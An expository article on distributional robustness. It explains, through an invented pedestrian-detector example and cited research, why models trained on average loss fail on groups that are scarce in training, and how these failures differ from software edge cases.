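# Distributional robustness: why learned models fail on common inputs that are scarce in their training data

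## Inputs that are common in use but scarce in training

Distributional robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working well when the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in its training data. Many systems are less robust than their overall scores suggest. A model that answers correctly 97 times in 100 can still fail often on inputs that are common in everyday use but scarce in its training data, such as a street in fog, a speaker with a regional accent, or a household object photographed in a country that contributed few training photographs.

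### Learned models and how developers test them

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect a training set, such as street photographs each labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program's answers come close to the labels.

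The usual measure of closeness is the loss, a number for each example that grows as the model's answer gets worse. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a pedestrian is present and the model gives that a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters with the lowest mean loss over all the training examples. Every example has the same weight in that mean, so a condition that appears in one photograph out of twenty supplies one-twentieth of the terms.

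Before release, developers run the model on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training, and report its accuracy (the share of correct answers) or error (the share of wrong ones). This helps catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the usual goal is high accuracy on a test set from the same distribution as the training set. Often both sets are drawn at random from a single collection. If 5% of the images in that collection show fog, then about 5% of the test set does too, regardless of how common fog is where people will use the model.

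A neural network, the type of model behind most current image, speech and language systems, turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers it uses to compute its answer. Two inputs with similar lists are close together in representation space. A dense region is a part of that space that contains many training examples.

### Groups and shares

A group, or subpopulation, is a set of inputs with some condition in common, such as foggy images or recordings of one dialect. Its training share, *p*, is its fraction of the training data, and its deployment share, *q*, is its fraction of the inputs the model receives in use.

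Take an invented pedestrian detector. Its developers trained it on a collection in which 95% of the images show clear conditions and 5% show low visibility, meaning fog, glare, heavy rain or darkness. It gets 2% of the clear images wrong and 30% of the low-visibility ones. On a test set with the same shares, the average error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

Now suppose that a carmaker sells the detector in a region where 20% of driving takes place in low visibility. The detector has not changed, and neither has its error in either condition, but the average has:

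0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%.

Counting images makes the source of the errors easier to see.

| Condition | Images in a test set of 10,000 | Errors | Images in 10,000 from actual use | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 190 | 8,000 | 160 |
| Low visibility | 500 | 150 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 10,000 | 760 |

In use, low visibility accounts for 600 of the 760 errors (79%) but only a fifth of the driving. Even in the test set, it accounted for 44% of errors. A developer who saw only the test total of 340 could not have known this.

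The calculation uses the two-group formula from *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), in which the error in use is the mean of the groups' errors, weighted by their deployment shares. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) derives a shortcut from the same assumption. The change in average error equals the change in the group's share times the gap between the two groups' errors, here 0.15 × 28 points = 4.2 points, the difference between 3.4% and 7.6%. For more than two groups, the paper proves that the average error can change by at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest group errors. A model with equal error in every group would therefore have the same average error under any mixture of them.

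These figures hold only if the kinds of images within each group stay the same. If the low-visibility images in the collection show light morning haze and the new region has dense mountain fog, the 30% error rate no longer applies, and the true error could be much higher than 7.6%.

### Two senses of "underrepresented"

People call a group underrepresented in two different situations, and the remedies are not the same.

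In one case, the group is scarcer in training than in use, so *p* is below *q*. For the detector, the shares are 5% and 20%. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, trace this mismatch to skewed sampling, for instance when developers gather data through a smartphone app, which reaches some people far more easily than others. The average test score is then a wrong forecast of performance in use. The detector's error rate was 3.4% in testing but 7.6% for drivers.

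In the other case, the group is a minority in both training and use. Suppose that low visibility makes up 5% of the training images and also 5% of driving. The forecast of 3.4% is then correct. But if the detector handles a million situations a day, 50,000 of them have low visibility, and at an error rate of 30% it gets 15,000 of those wrong. Suresh and Guttag note that a model can be less robust for a group with a 5% share even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. To reduce these errors when the sample already matches use, developers would have to collect more of the group than its share of use, or train in some other way.

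The two can also occur together. In the detector's new region, low visibility accounts for a minority of driving and an even smaller share of the training data. Below, an input counts as underrepresented if its group's share of the training data is small compared with either the group's share in deployment or the shares of other groups.

A group that makes up a small share of the training data can still have many examples. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembled twelve datasets to study the problem. In one of them, a set of chest X-rays, the largest group has 299,089 training images and the smallest has 574, or 0.2% of the data. In a dataset ten times the size, the same share would be several thousand images, perhaps enough to learn from. A small share also doesn't guarantee a high error. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and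 colleagues, 2026) found that some quite unbalanced training mixtures do about as well as an even one. Scarcity is a reason to measure a group's error separately, because a group's share alone doesn't show whether the model fails on it.

### What these inputs are not

Three other kinds of difficult input often come up in the same discussions.

Some inputs come from groups that are absent from the training data, so *p* is zero. Researchers usually call handling them domain generalisation. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test datasets built around real changes in data, gives the example of automatic wildlife cameras. The model trains on photographs from one set of cameras and is tested on photographs from others, with different lighting, angles and vegetation. It has a few examples to learn from when a group is underrepresented, but when a group is absent it must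 rely on whatever carries over from other groups. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the border between the two cases is not sharp, because a group may be present in training at a very low frequency. For example, if three images in a collection of 100,000 show snow, it makes little difference whether snow is called scarce or unseen.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define adversarial examples as alterations of existing data points that someone designs to mislead a model. For example, an attacker may search through thousands of tiny changes to an image for one that makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Fog is different because drivers encounter it without anyone designing it to mislead the model.

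Other events are rare in use too, with a tiny *q* as well as a tiny *p*. Suppose that one situation in a hundred million involves a light aircraft landing on a motorway. A service that handles a million situations a day would encounter this three or four times a year. Such events can matter a great deal for safety, but developers can hardly collect many examples of them. They can collect images of fog on any foggy morning, so it is harder to excuse leaving those out of a training set.

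### Measuring the worst group

Average accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on one group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The invented detector has an average accuracy of 96.6% on the test set and a worst-group accuracy of 70%. Pan and colleagues also use adjusted accuracy, which gives each group equal weight regardless of size. The detector's adjusted accuracy would be 84%.

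Real gaps can be about this large. One of the models Koh and colleagues tested classifies land use in satellite images. Its accuracy was 55.3% in one region of the world and 32.8% in another.

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose the detector's low-visibility images are split into glare, with 1% of the training data, and everything else, with 4%. If the error is 70% in glare and 20% in the rest, the combined error is still 30%, but worst-group accuracy drops from 70% to 30% even though the detector has not changed. Finer groups expose more failures but leave fewer test images in each. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about 100 with glare, and chance alone could move the measured error by about nine percentage points in either direction. The results also won't show any group that nobody thought to define.

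Yang and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the gold standard in this field but object to relying on it alone. In their experiments, improving worst-group accuracy worsened other important measures, such as worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct). For example, a detector that treats every shadow as a pedestrian would miss few pedestrians in fog, but it would often make the car brake unnecessarily.

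### Subpopulation shift and the older name

In a subpopulation shift, the groups' shares change between training and use while each group itself stays the same, as when the detector moves to a foggier region. Kim and colleagues simulated such a shift to test TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. They gave two majority groups 45% of the training data each and two minority groups 5% each, then tested on all four groups in equal parts. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst one. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could be sure that only the shares had changed, which is seldom possible with real-world data.

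The term "distributional robustness" originally meant something else. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that give sound results even when the data contain outliers, such as faulty measurements. A separate line of work began in operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that would maximise expected profit under the least favourable distribution of demand with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye with the name "distributionally robust optimisation" (DRO), which later became the dominant label for this approach. In machine learning, DRO means training for the worst case over a chosen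 set of data distributions.

The two traditions take nearly opposite approaches. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference by timing: classical robust statistics tries to correct errors that entered the data before the statistician makes a decision, whereas DRO guards against a change that comes after it. A method of the older kind might well treat a handful of odd-looking foggy images as contamination, and could then discount the examples that the detector most needs. From here on, the term has its newer sense, and mostly the narrower one of robustness to changes in the groups' shares.

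### Three causes

Models do worse on these inputs partly because people tend to select training data from the sources that are easiest to reach, which rarely match the places where a model will be used. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) mentions that popular image datasets draw mostly on western Europe and the United States.

The training objective is a second cause. Duchi and colleagues stress that a low average loss does not guarantee a low loss in every subpopulation. Training to minimize average loss can therefore produce a model that performs well on the large groups and badly on a small one.

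*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) found that the further an input's representation inside the model lies from regions dense with training examples, the less likely the model is to get that input right.

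## How these failures differ from edge cases in ordinary software

Ordinary software also works on most inputs and fails on a few, which programmers call edge cases. People often use the same term for foggy scenes in which a pedestrian detector fails. The shared term can lead people to think that developers could find and repair the detector's failures as they would a faulty line of code.

### How testers find edge cases

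Conventional testing starts from a specification, which sets out what a program should do with each permitted input. Suppose a hotel's booking program can repeat a reservation one year later. Under its specification, the new booking should keep the same day and month, except that 29 February should become 28 February. The programmer forgot the exception and just added one to the year. A booking for 14 June 2028 correctly becomes one for 14 June 2029. But a booking for 29 February 2028 becomes one for 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and the program stops with an error message.

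A tester can find this mistake without seeing the code. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from an international body that certifies software testers, describes equivalence partitioning. The tester divides the possible inputs into partitions, and the program should process every input in a partition the same way. If one input exposes a defect, any other in its partition should too, so one test per partition is enough. For the booking function, a leap year has three partitions: the dates up to 28 February, 29 February alone, and the dates from 1 March. Three tests therefore cover all 366 dates, and the test for 29 February exposes the mistake.

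Boundary-value analysis adds tests at the ends of each partition, such as 28 February and 1 March, because programmers are more likely to make mistakes there. In an example from ISTQB, a programmer writes "x = 10" where the condition should be "x ≤ 10". Tests at 10 and 11 both give the right result, but a test at 9 is likely to reveal the mistake.

A corner case, in this older sense, is a point where several unusual conditions meet. For example, a guest in Tokyo might book a room in Lisbon when it is 29 February in Tokyo but still 28 February at the hotel. Testers can list such combinations in a decision table, with one column for each. The table grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions give up to 1,024 columns, but it is finite and comes from the program's rules. Inputs at a boundary or a special combination of those rules are logical edge cases.

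### The booking function and the pedestrian detector

The invented detector from the previous section, which gets 30% of low-visibility images wrong, might output "no pedestrian" when someone steps onto a crossing on a foggy morning.

| Question | Booking function, 29 February | Detector, low visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Can a tester derive the failure from the specification? | Yes, with a calendar | No, it depends on the training data |
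| What does the failure look like? | An error message | A wrong answer in the usual form |
| How much of the group fails? | All of it | About 30% |
| Can developers repair it in isolation? | Yes, with one line | Seldom, because retraining affects other inputs |
| When may testing stop? | After a test of each partition and boundary | When the estimated error rate is low and precise enough |

A specification that mentions fog would prompt a careful tester to try foggy images, but two detectors with the same specification can still fail on different inputs because they had different training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case relative to the training data, as an input whose probability under the training distribution is close to zero. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once developers train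 on it. This definition suits absent groups better than scarce ones. Low-visibility images make up 5% of the invented detector's training data, which is not close to zero, yet its error rate on them is still 30%.

The booking program stopped because the date was impossible. An image classifier can compute an answer from any grid of pixels, so it has no equivalent of an impossible date. In a guide to testing machine-learning systems, Jordan warns that these systems often fail silently. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, because a programmer could just as easily have written a booking function that silently moved the guest to 1 March, and developers can make a detector raise an alarm when its confidence is low.

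A detector with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its failure on that image is as repeatable as an ordinary program's failure on 29 February. But testers can't be sure how it will do on the next image. Of the 500 low-visibility images in the test set, the detector gets 350 right and 150 wrong, and nobody can write down a simple rule that separates them. Equivalence partitioning assumes that one member of a set can stand for the rest, and that assumption doesn't hold here.

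Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a calculator, which a programmer can make ignore spaces so that two ways of typing the same sum always give the same result. An image classifier, however, can give different answers to two images that look the same to a person. Zhao also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Many language models also choose words partly at random, so even an identical prompt can produce a different answer.

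The programmer can fix the booking function by adding the missing exception, without changing the results for the other 365 dates. The detector processes all images with the same parameters and has no separate code for fog, so retraining it on more foggy images can also change its answers on clear ones. Jordan warns that a change can improve the overall score but make results worse on a critical subset of the data. Some newer released models have lost accuracy on inputs that older generations handled.

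ISTQB measures coverage as the share of identified partitions that the tests have exercised, so 100% is a natural stopping point. Reaching 100% doesn't prove that the program is correct. ISTQB notes that tests can run every statement in a program and still miss a division by zero that occurs only with certain data.

Testers have to estimate the detector's error rate instead. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 in fog, they would need about 3,000 independent foggy images, each with a pedestrian, and the detector would have to miss none of them. A detector that missed one in 1,000 would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Video frames from a single foggy drive would not count as independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

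### "Corner case" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term "corner case" and now use it in several ways. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, notes that some researchers mean any input on which a model behaves wrongly, while others mean a rare combination of input values. Bogdoll, Heidecker and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, use it for data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation, and that are rare or absent in datasets. That definition covers both a light aircraft on a motorway, which is rare everywhere, and fog on a busy crossing, which may be common on the road but scarce in the data.

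Florian Heidecker and colleagues also worked on a taxonomy that sorts driving corner cases by where the unusual element lies. Schmidt and colleagues summarise its main levels:

- **Pixel:** some or many pixel values fall outside the expected range, as in an overexposed image.
- **Domain:** the whole scene looks different, because of fog or an unfamiliar location, for example.
- **Object:** something unfamiliar appears, such as an animal the model has never seen.
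- **Scene:** familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number.
- **Scenario:** the difficulty develops over time, as when a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car.

Heidecker's version adds a layer for cases that arise from the machine-learning method. Their causes include imbalanced training data, model design, and a mismatch between training and deployment. This mismatch is the taxonomy's closest equivalent to subpopulation shift.

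A developer can use these levels as a checklist of conditions to photograph, but they are less useful for deciding which conditions to photograph most, because they don't include how often each one occurs. Fog and volcanic ash both belong to the domain level, although drivers in most cities encounter only fog. Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists draw on situations humans find difficult and ignore what a particular dataset covers. They mention an earlier classification that treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though BMW and Daimler have driving systems that operate only in traffic jams.

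Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, partly blames the held-out test set for developers overlooking these cases. In Greer's view, testing that consists of estimating an error rate on a reference dataset discourages developers from looking for other failures, including corner cases with severe consequences. Tests on shifted data have the same weakness because they also produce an error rate on a reference dataset. Greer recommends learning from software engineering, where testers deliberately search for inputs that break a program.

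This argument is strongest for very rare events. A random test set of 10,000 driving images will almost certainly contain no aircraft on the road, so the results can't show how the detector handles one. But they already include the detector's errors in low visibility, which testers would see if they counted errors separately for each level of visibility.

### When unusual cases are the normal workload

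Truong (2026) objects that machine-learning researchers treat edge cases in medicine as statistical outliers, although clinicians routinely see atypical symptoms and patients with several diseases at once. Truong therefore calls the edge-case frame a category error and wants clinical experts to govern any evaluation on such cases. In Truong's account, the most dangerous failures are calm, plausible answers given when the patient needs urgent care.

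Unusual cases could make up most of the work even if each unusual feature is rare. Suppose that doctors regard twenty features as atypical, that each occurs in 5% of patients, and that they occur independently. Then 0.95²⁰ of patients, or about 36%, have none of them, and 64% have at least one. Real symptoms and diseases tend to occur together, which would lower the 64%, but patients with none of these features could still be in the minority.

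Truong's examples also include rare but catastrophic conditions, for which the argument doesn't work as stated. A condition that affects one patient in 100,000 is not part of a doctor's ordinary day, however important it is to recognise. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) argue that training optimised for the population average favours common presentations over rare ones. Their argument does extend to rare conditions, because it concerns training rather than the clinic. Massachusetts General Hospital makes the same argument on a web page also titled *The Average Patient Fallacy*, writing, "This isn't a bug—it's how the math works." A programmer would find no mistake in the training code, because the code works as intended.

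### Ordinary software that fails on common inputs

The example used so far, 29 February, is both rare and awkward, but ordinary programs also fail on common inputs that their programmers overlooked. In 2010 the programmer Patrick McKenzie published a list of 40 false assumptions about people's names. He wrote it after a computer system rejected John Graham-Cumming's surname for having invalid characters (quoted in Durusau, *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, 2014). Shine Solutions' *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names* (2018) criticizes online forms that still require a first and a last name, often in unaccented letters only.

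A form that accepts only the letters A to Z in names would reject the names of millions of people, so software bugs, like the failures of learned models, can affect common inputs. The causes are somewhat similar too, since programmers tend to think of the names they know, much as developers collect the photographs they can easily reach. But the form's failure comes from a rule. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that Graham-Cumming, O'Brien and Núñez will fail every time, and a programmer can change it in minutes.

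### Testing by frequency of use

Software engineers have also long weighted their tests by how people use a program. John Musa, a software development manager at Bell Labs, promoted the operational profile, a list of a program's operations with the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa applies it to a call-forwarding service, assigning 85 of 500 test cases (17%) to processing fax calls. He gives critical operations extra weight, and recommends considering release when the failure rate falls to half the target, if no serious failures remain unresolved. The statistical stopping rule in the table above therefore applies to ordinary software as well as machine learning.

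This weighting is used because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

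Zhao writes the probability of failure for a simple program as a sum over all inputs *x*:

P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) × F(*x*),

where P(*x*) is the probability that a user supplies *x*, and F(*x*) is 1 if the program fails on it and 0 otherwise. Grouping the inputs turns this sum into the weighted average that gave the invented detector its 7.6% error in the foggier region. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) treats ordinary accuracy testing as an estimate of the same probability, on the assumption that the test set represents actual use.

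In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe operational-profile testing as established for conventional systems but at an early stage for learned components. They knew of only two recent works that explicitly used it for learned components. Zhao now proposes extending it to language models, and gives an example of why the mix of questions matters. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Average accuracy would be about 84% for a user who asks four questions of the first type for every one of the second, and about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

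Developers may not know the profile before release, but Musa thinks they can usually estimate it from business plans or earlier versions, and that even an imperfect profile is much better than none. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) cautions, however, that a testing plan that is best for one profile may do badly under another, and recommends choosing a plan that performs reasonably well across the plausible profiles. In its numerical example, the best plan for a known profile gave an expected reliability of 0.4809, and the robust plan gave 0.477. Distributionally robust optimisation applies similar reasoning to training a model.

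The step from an operation to a single test does not carry over so easily to learned models. For each operation, Musa's testers choose among equivalence classes and then pick one value from the chosen class. That is reasonable for a fax call to a local number, because the program should handle all local numbers alike. One photograph of a foggy crossing is a much weaker test of foggy crossings. Zhao would therefore have testers estimate both how often each task occurs and how often the system succeeds across the different forms the task takes in use.

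### Learned parts inside hand-written code

Few products consist of a learned model alone, and the surrounding code can make the model's errors more or less harmful. Dong and colleagues, who work with underwater and ground robots, derive requirements for a robot's learned components from safety targets for the whole machine.

Suppose a car brakes only after its detector finds a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. If the detector finds pedestrians in 98% of clear frames and 70% of foggy ones, and the errors are independent, the first three frames trigger braking 94% of the time in clear conditions (0.98³) but only 34% of the time in fog (0.7³). A programmer could raise the figure in fog to 78% by changing one line of code to require only two frames out of three. This would fix the car's behaviour without improving the detector, but the car would also brake more often for nothing. Some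 recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo involve failures that are hard to attribute to the learned part or the written rules alone.

Learned models and ordinary software differ less than the table suggests. Both can fail silently, fail on common inputs and need statistical testing. But when a hand-written program fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to a rule and work out from it which other inputs will fail, though in a very large program the search may take weeks. A failure that comes from a learned model's training usually has no such rule behind it. The developers of a name form can see from one line of code that the form will reject O'Brien, but the developers of a pedestrian detector have to collect foggy images and measure how many it gets wrong.

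## Theory: why minimising average loss neglects small groups

The mean loss that average-loss training minimises splits into one part for each group. If *n*₁ of the *n* examples come from one group and *n*₂ from another, then

average loss = (*n*₁/*n*) × *L*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *L*₂ = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two groups' own mean losses and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their training shares. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use the same identity for any number of groups. At shares of 95% and 5%, a change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 is an improvement on average even if it raises the minority's loss by 0.18.

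A small weight in the average harms a group only in combination with another factor, such as groups that need different models, a shortage of examples, a shortcut, or users who give up on the product. If one model had the lowest possible loss in both groups, it would also have the lowest average loss whatever the groups' shares of the data, and training that found it would leave neither group worse off.

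### A trade-off between groups

Call the pedestrian detector from the earlier sections model A. It gets 2% of clear images and 30% of low-visibility images wrong. Suppose that the same training data and the same type of network could also have produced a model B, which gets 3.5% and 12% wrong. Counting each error as a loss of 1, A's average at a 5% training share is 3.4%, as before, and B's is

0.95 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 12% = 3.9%.

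Average-loss training therefore selects A. Which model is better for drivers depends on *q*, the share of low-visibility images in deployment. Their error rates are equal when 2(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 3.5(1 − *q*) + 12*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 7.7%. Above that, B makes fewer errors. In the region where 20% of driving takes place in low visibility, A gets 7.6% of images wrong and B gets 5.2% wrong.

If low visibility also makes up 5% of driving, A makes the fewest errors, and nothing has gone wrong in training. Developers who still prefer B need to change the training objective, for example by using distributionally robust optimisation to minimise the worst group's loss.

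Kim and colleagues prove that exact average-loss training can't narrow the gap between two groups as the majority's share grows. Let the gap be the minority's loss minus the majority's. Suppose that *f* is the best model when the majority's share is *r*, and *g* is the best at a larger share *s*. At share *r*, the average loss of *f* is no higher than that of *g*, and at share *s* the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling terms leaves

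(*s* − *r*) × (gap of *f* − gap of *g*) ≤ 0,

so the gap of *g* is at least as large as the gap of *f*. Kim and colleagues state the result for groups that differ in a shortcut, but this argument works for any two groups. It assumes that training finds the exact minimum, and it leaves open how large the gap is or how fast it grows.

If no available model gets 2% wrong in clear images and 12% in low visibility, one possible reason is that the models are too simple. Duchi and colleagues give an example with a straight line, presented here without the random noise. The model predicts a number *y* from a number *x* by the rule *y* = *θx*. In 85% of the examples, *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the right answer is *x*. In the other 15%, *x* lies between −1 and 0 and the right answer is −*x*. The rule is perfect for the majority when the slope *θ* is 1 and for the minority when it is −1.

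If the loss is the absolute error and the examples are spread evenly, the mean losses are (1 − *θ*)/2 for the majority and (1 + *θ*)/2 for the minority. The average loss falls until *θ* reaches 1, where the majority's loss is 0 and the minority's is 1. Training therefore produces the same line as it would without the minority's examples. With squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the best slope is 0.7, so the minority has a small influence.

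A V-shaped model would fit both groups perfectly, and the trade-off would disappear. Large neural networks are flexible enough to avoid many such trade-offs, but not all, because sometimes the same input has different right answers in different groups. For example, "pants" means trousers to most Americans and underwear to most Britons, and a translation system without information about the writer has to favour one meaning.

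### Too few examples

A flexible model still has to learn each group's pattern from data. Rolf and colleagues assume that a group's loss follows a scaling law, roughly

*L* ≈ *σ*²/*m*ᵃ + *τ*²/*n*ᵇ + *δ*,

where *m* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups together. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive, and the other constants can differ between groups. Only more examples of the group itself reduce the first term. Examples from any group reduce the second, and no amount of data reduces the third.

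How much a group benefits from other groups' data depends on what the groups have in common. The second term vanishes if developers train a separate model for each group, since other groups' data then don't help, and the first vanishes if group membership is irrelevant to the task. Rolf and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, a linear model in which two groups share *d* weights but each has its own constant. The extra error then has one part proportional to 1/*m*, from estimating the group's constant, and another of order *d*/*n*, from estimating the shared weights. Similarly, a detector might learn the shape of a pedestrian from all its images but learn how fog blurs that shape only from the foggy ones.

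Suppose only the first term matters, its exponent is ½, and *σ* is the same for both groups. A group with a 5% share then has 1/19 as many examples as the other 95%, so its loss is √19 ≈ 4.4 times as high. To halve the smaller group's loss, developers would need four times as many examples from that group.

Rolf and colleagues show that, under this law, a training set of fixed size gives the lowest average loss in use when each group's share of it is proportional to (*qσ*²)^(1/(*a*+1)). Under the assumptions just made, a group with 5% of use should get about 12% of the training data. Compared with a 5% training share, this cuts the minority's loss by 36%, raises the majority's by 4% and lowers the average by about 3%. So even a developer who cares only about the average may do better by giving a small group a larger share of the training data than its share of use.

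Giving the existing examples more weight isn't equivalent to collecting new ones. If low-visibility images make up 5% of the training data but 20% of the images the model meets in use, a developer can multiply the loss of each low-visibility image by 4 and that of each clear image by about 0.84. The weighted average then reflects the mix of images in use, but the training set contains no new foggy streets. Rolf and colleagues point out that these weighted averages can vary widely from one sample to the next when a group is severely underrepresented, because a few examples account for so much of the total.

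Rolf and colleagues assume the scaling law rather than derive it from how neural networks work. When they fitted it to five datasets, it captured the main trends, but the exponents often differed between groups, whereas the formula for the best mixture assumes they are the same. Quite different constants could also fit the same data.

### The long tail

The scaling law treats a group as uniform, but "low visibility" covers many kinds of scene, from a cyclist in drizzle to a child in a dark coat under a broken street lamp. In a long-tailed distribution, a few kinds are common and many are rare. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks what a learner should do with a kind of input that appears only once in its training data.

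The difficulty is that one example doesn't reveal how common its kind is. It may belong to a kind that makes up about one in *n* inputs, where *n* is the size of the training set, and such a kind will come up again in use. Or it may be a freak that will almost never recur. Learning the label of a freak brings almost no benefit, while ignoring the other sort of example costs accuracy every time its kind returns. Feldman proves that, when the labels are correct,

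expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ*₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong).

Here *τ*₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. If *α* is the frequency of a kind picked at random, then

*τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E stands for the average over kinds.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and *τ*₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten labels, a learner that guessed on all of these would add about 7 percentage points to its error (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9). The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

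Feldman counts an example's label as memorised if a model predicts it correctly after training on that example, but would probably get it wrong if trained only on the rest of the data. In Feldman's theoretical model, the other examples often provide little information about the label of an example that appears only once. An accurate learner therefore has to memorise such labels, including those of outliers.

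Under this theory, small groups have higher error even with the best possible learner. Feldman compares two groups, each with 5,000 kinds of input, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. The lowest achievable error is 1.8% in the larger group and 11.3% in the smaller, because more of the smaller group's kinds never appear in training. Limits on memorisation widen the gap. If including an example in training can raise the model's chance of getting it right by at most 0.5, the error increases by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. Several common techniques impose such limits, including regularisation (a penalty on complex models), compression, and differential privacy, which restricts how much any one person's data can affect the model.

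The argument depends on what Feldman calls coupling, which means that when a model learns one example of a kind, it also tends to get other examples of that kind right. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from the training data of image datasets, and accuracy fell significantly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), however, says it is unclear how far the theory's settings carry over to more typical datasets, and that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong.

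### Shortcuts

More data doesn't always help, because a model may rely on a feature that works well for the majority of examples and badly for the rest. Suppose half of the detector's images contain a pedestrian, and the detector measures two features, the shape of a person and a painted crossing. In 95% of the training images, there is either a pedestrian at a crossing or neither a pedestrian nor a crossing. The other 5% show someone stepping into the road away from any crossing, or an empty crossing.

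Let the shape measurement *z*₁ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +√2 if a pedestrian is present and −√2 if not. The crossing measurement *z*₂ is also normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +√2 if a crossing is present and −√2 if not. This is a simple case of the Gaussian model that Pan and colleagues analyse. The detector reports a pedestrian when *z*₁ + *wz*₂ is above zero, and training sets the weight *w*.

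When a pedestrian is at a crossing, the sum has a mean of √2(1 + *w*), and when a pedestrian is away from one, √2(1 − *w*). Its standard deviation is √(1 + *w*²) in both cases. By symmetry, the accuracies on all images are

agree: Φ(√2(1 + *w*)/√(1 + *w*²))

disagree: Φ(√2(1 − *w*)/√(1 + *w*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Ignoring the crossing (*w* = 0) gives 92.1% in both groups. The table shows the weight with the highest average accuracy for different training mixtures.

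| Images where the features agree | Best weight *w* | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 95.6% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 97.3% | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 0.86 | 97.7% | 55.8% | 97.3% |

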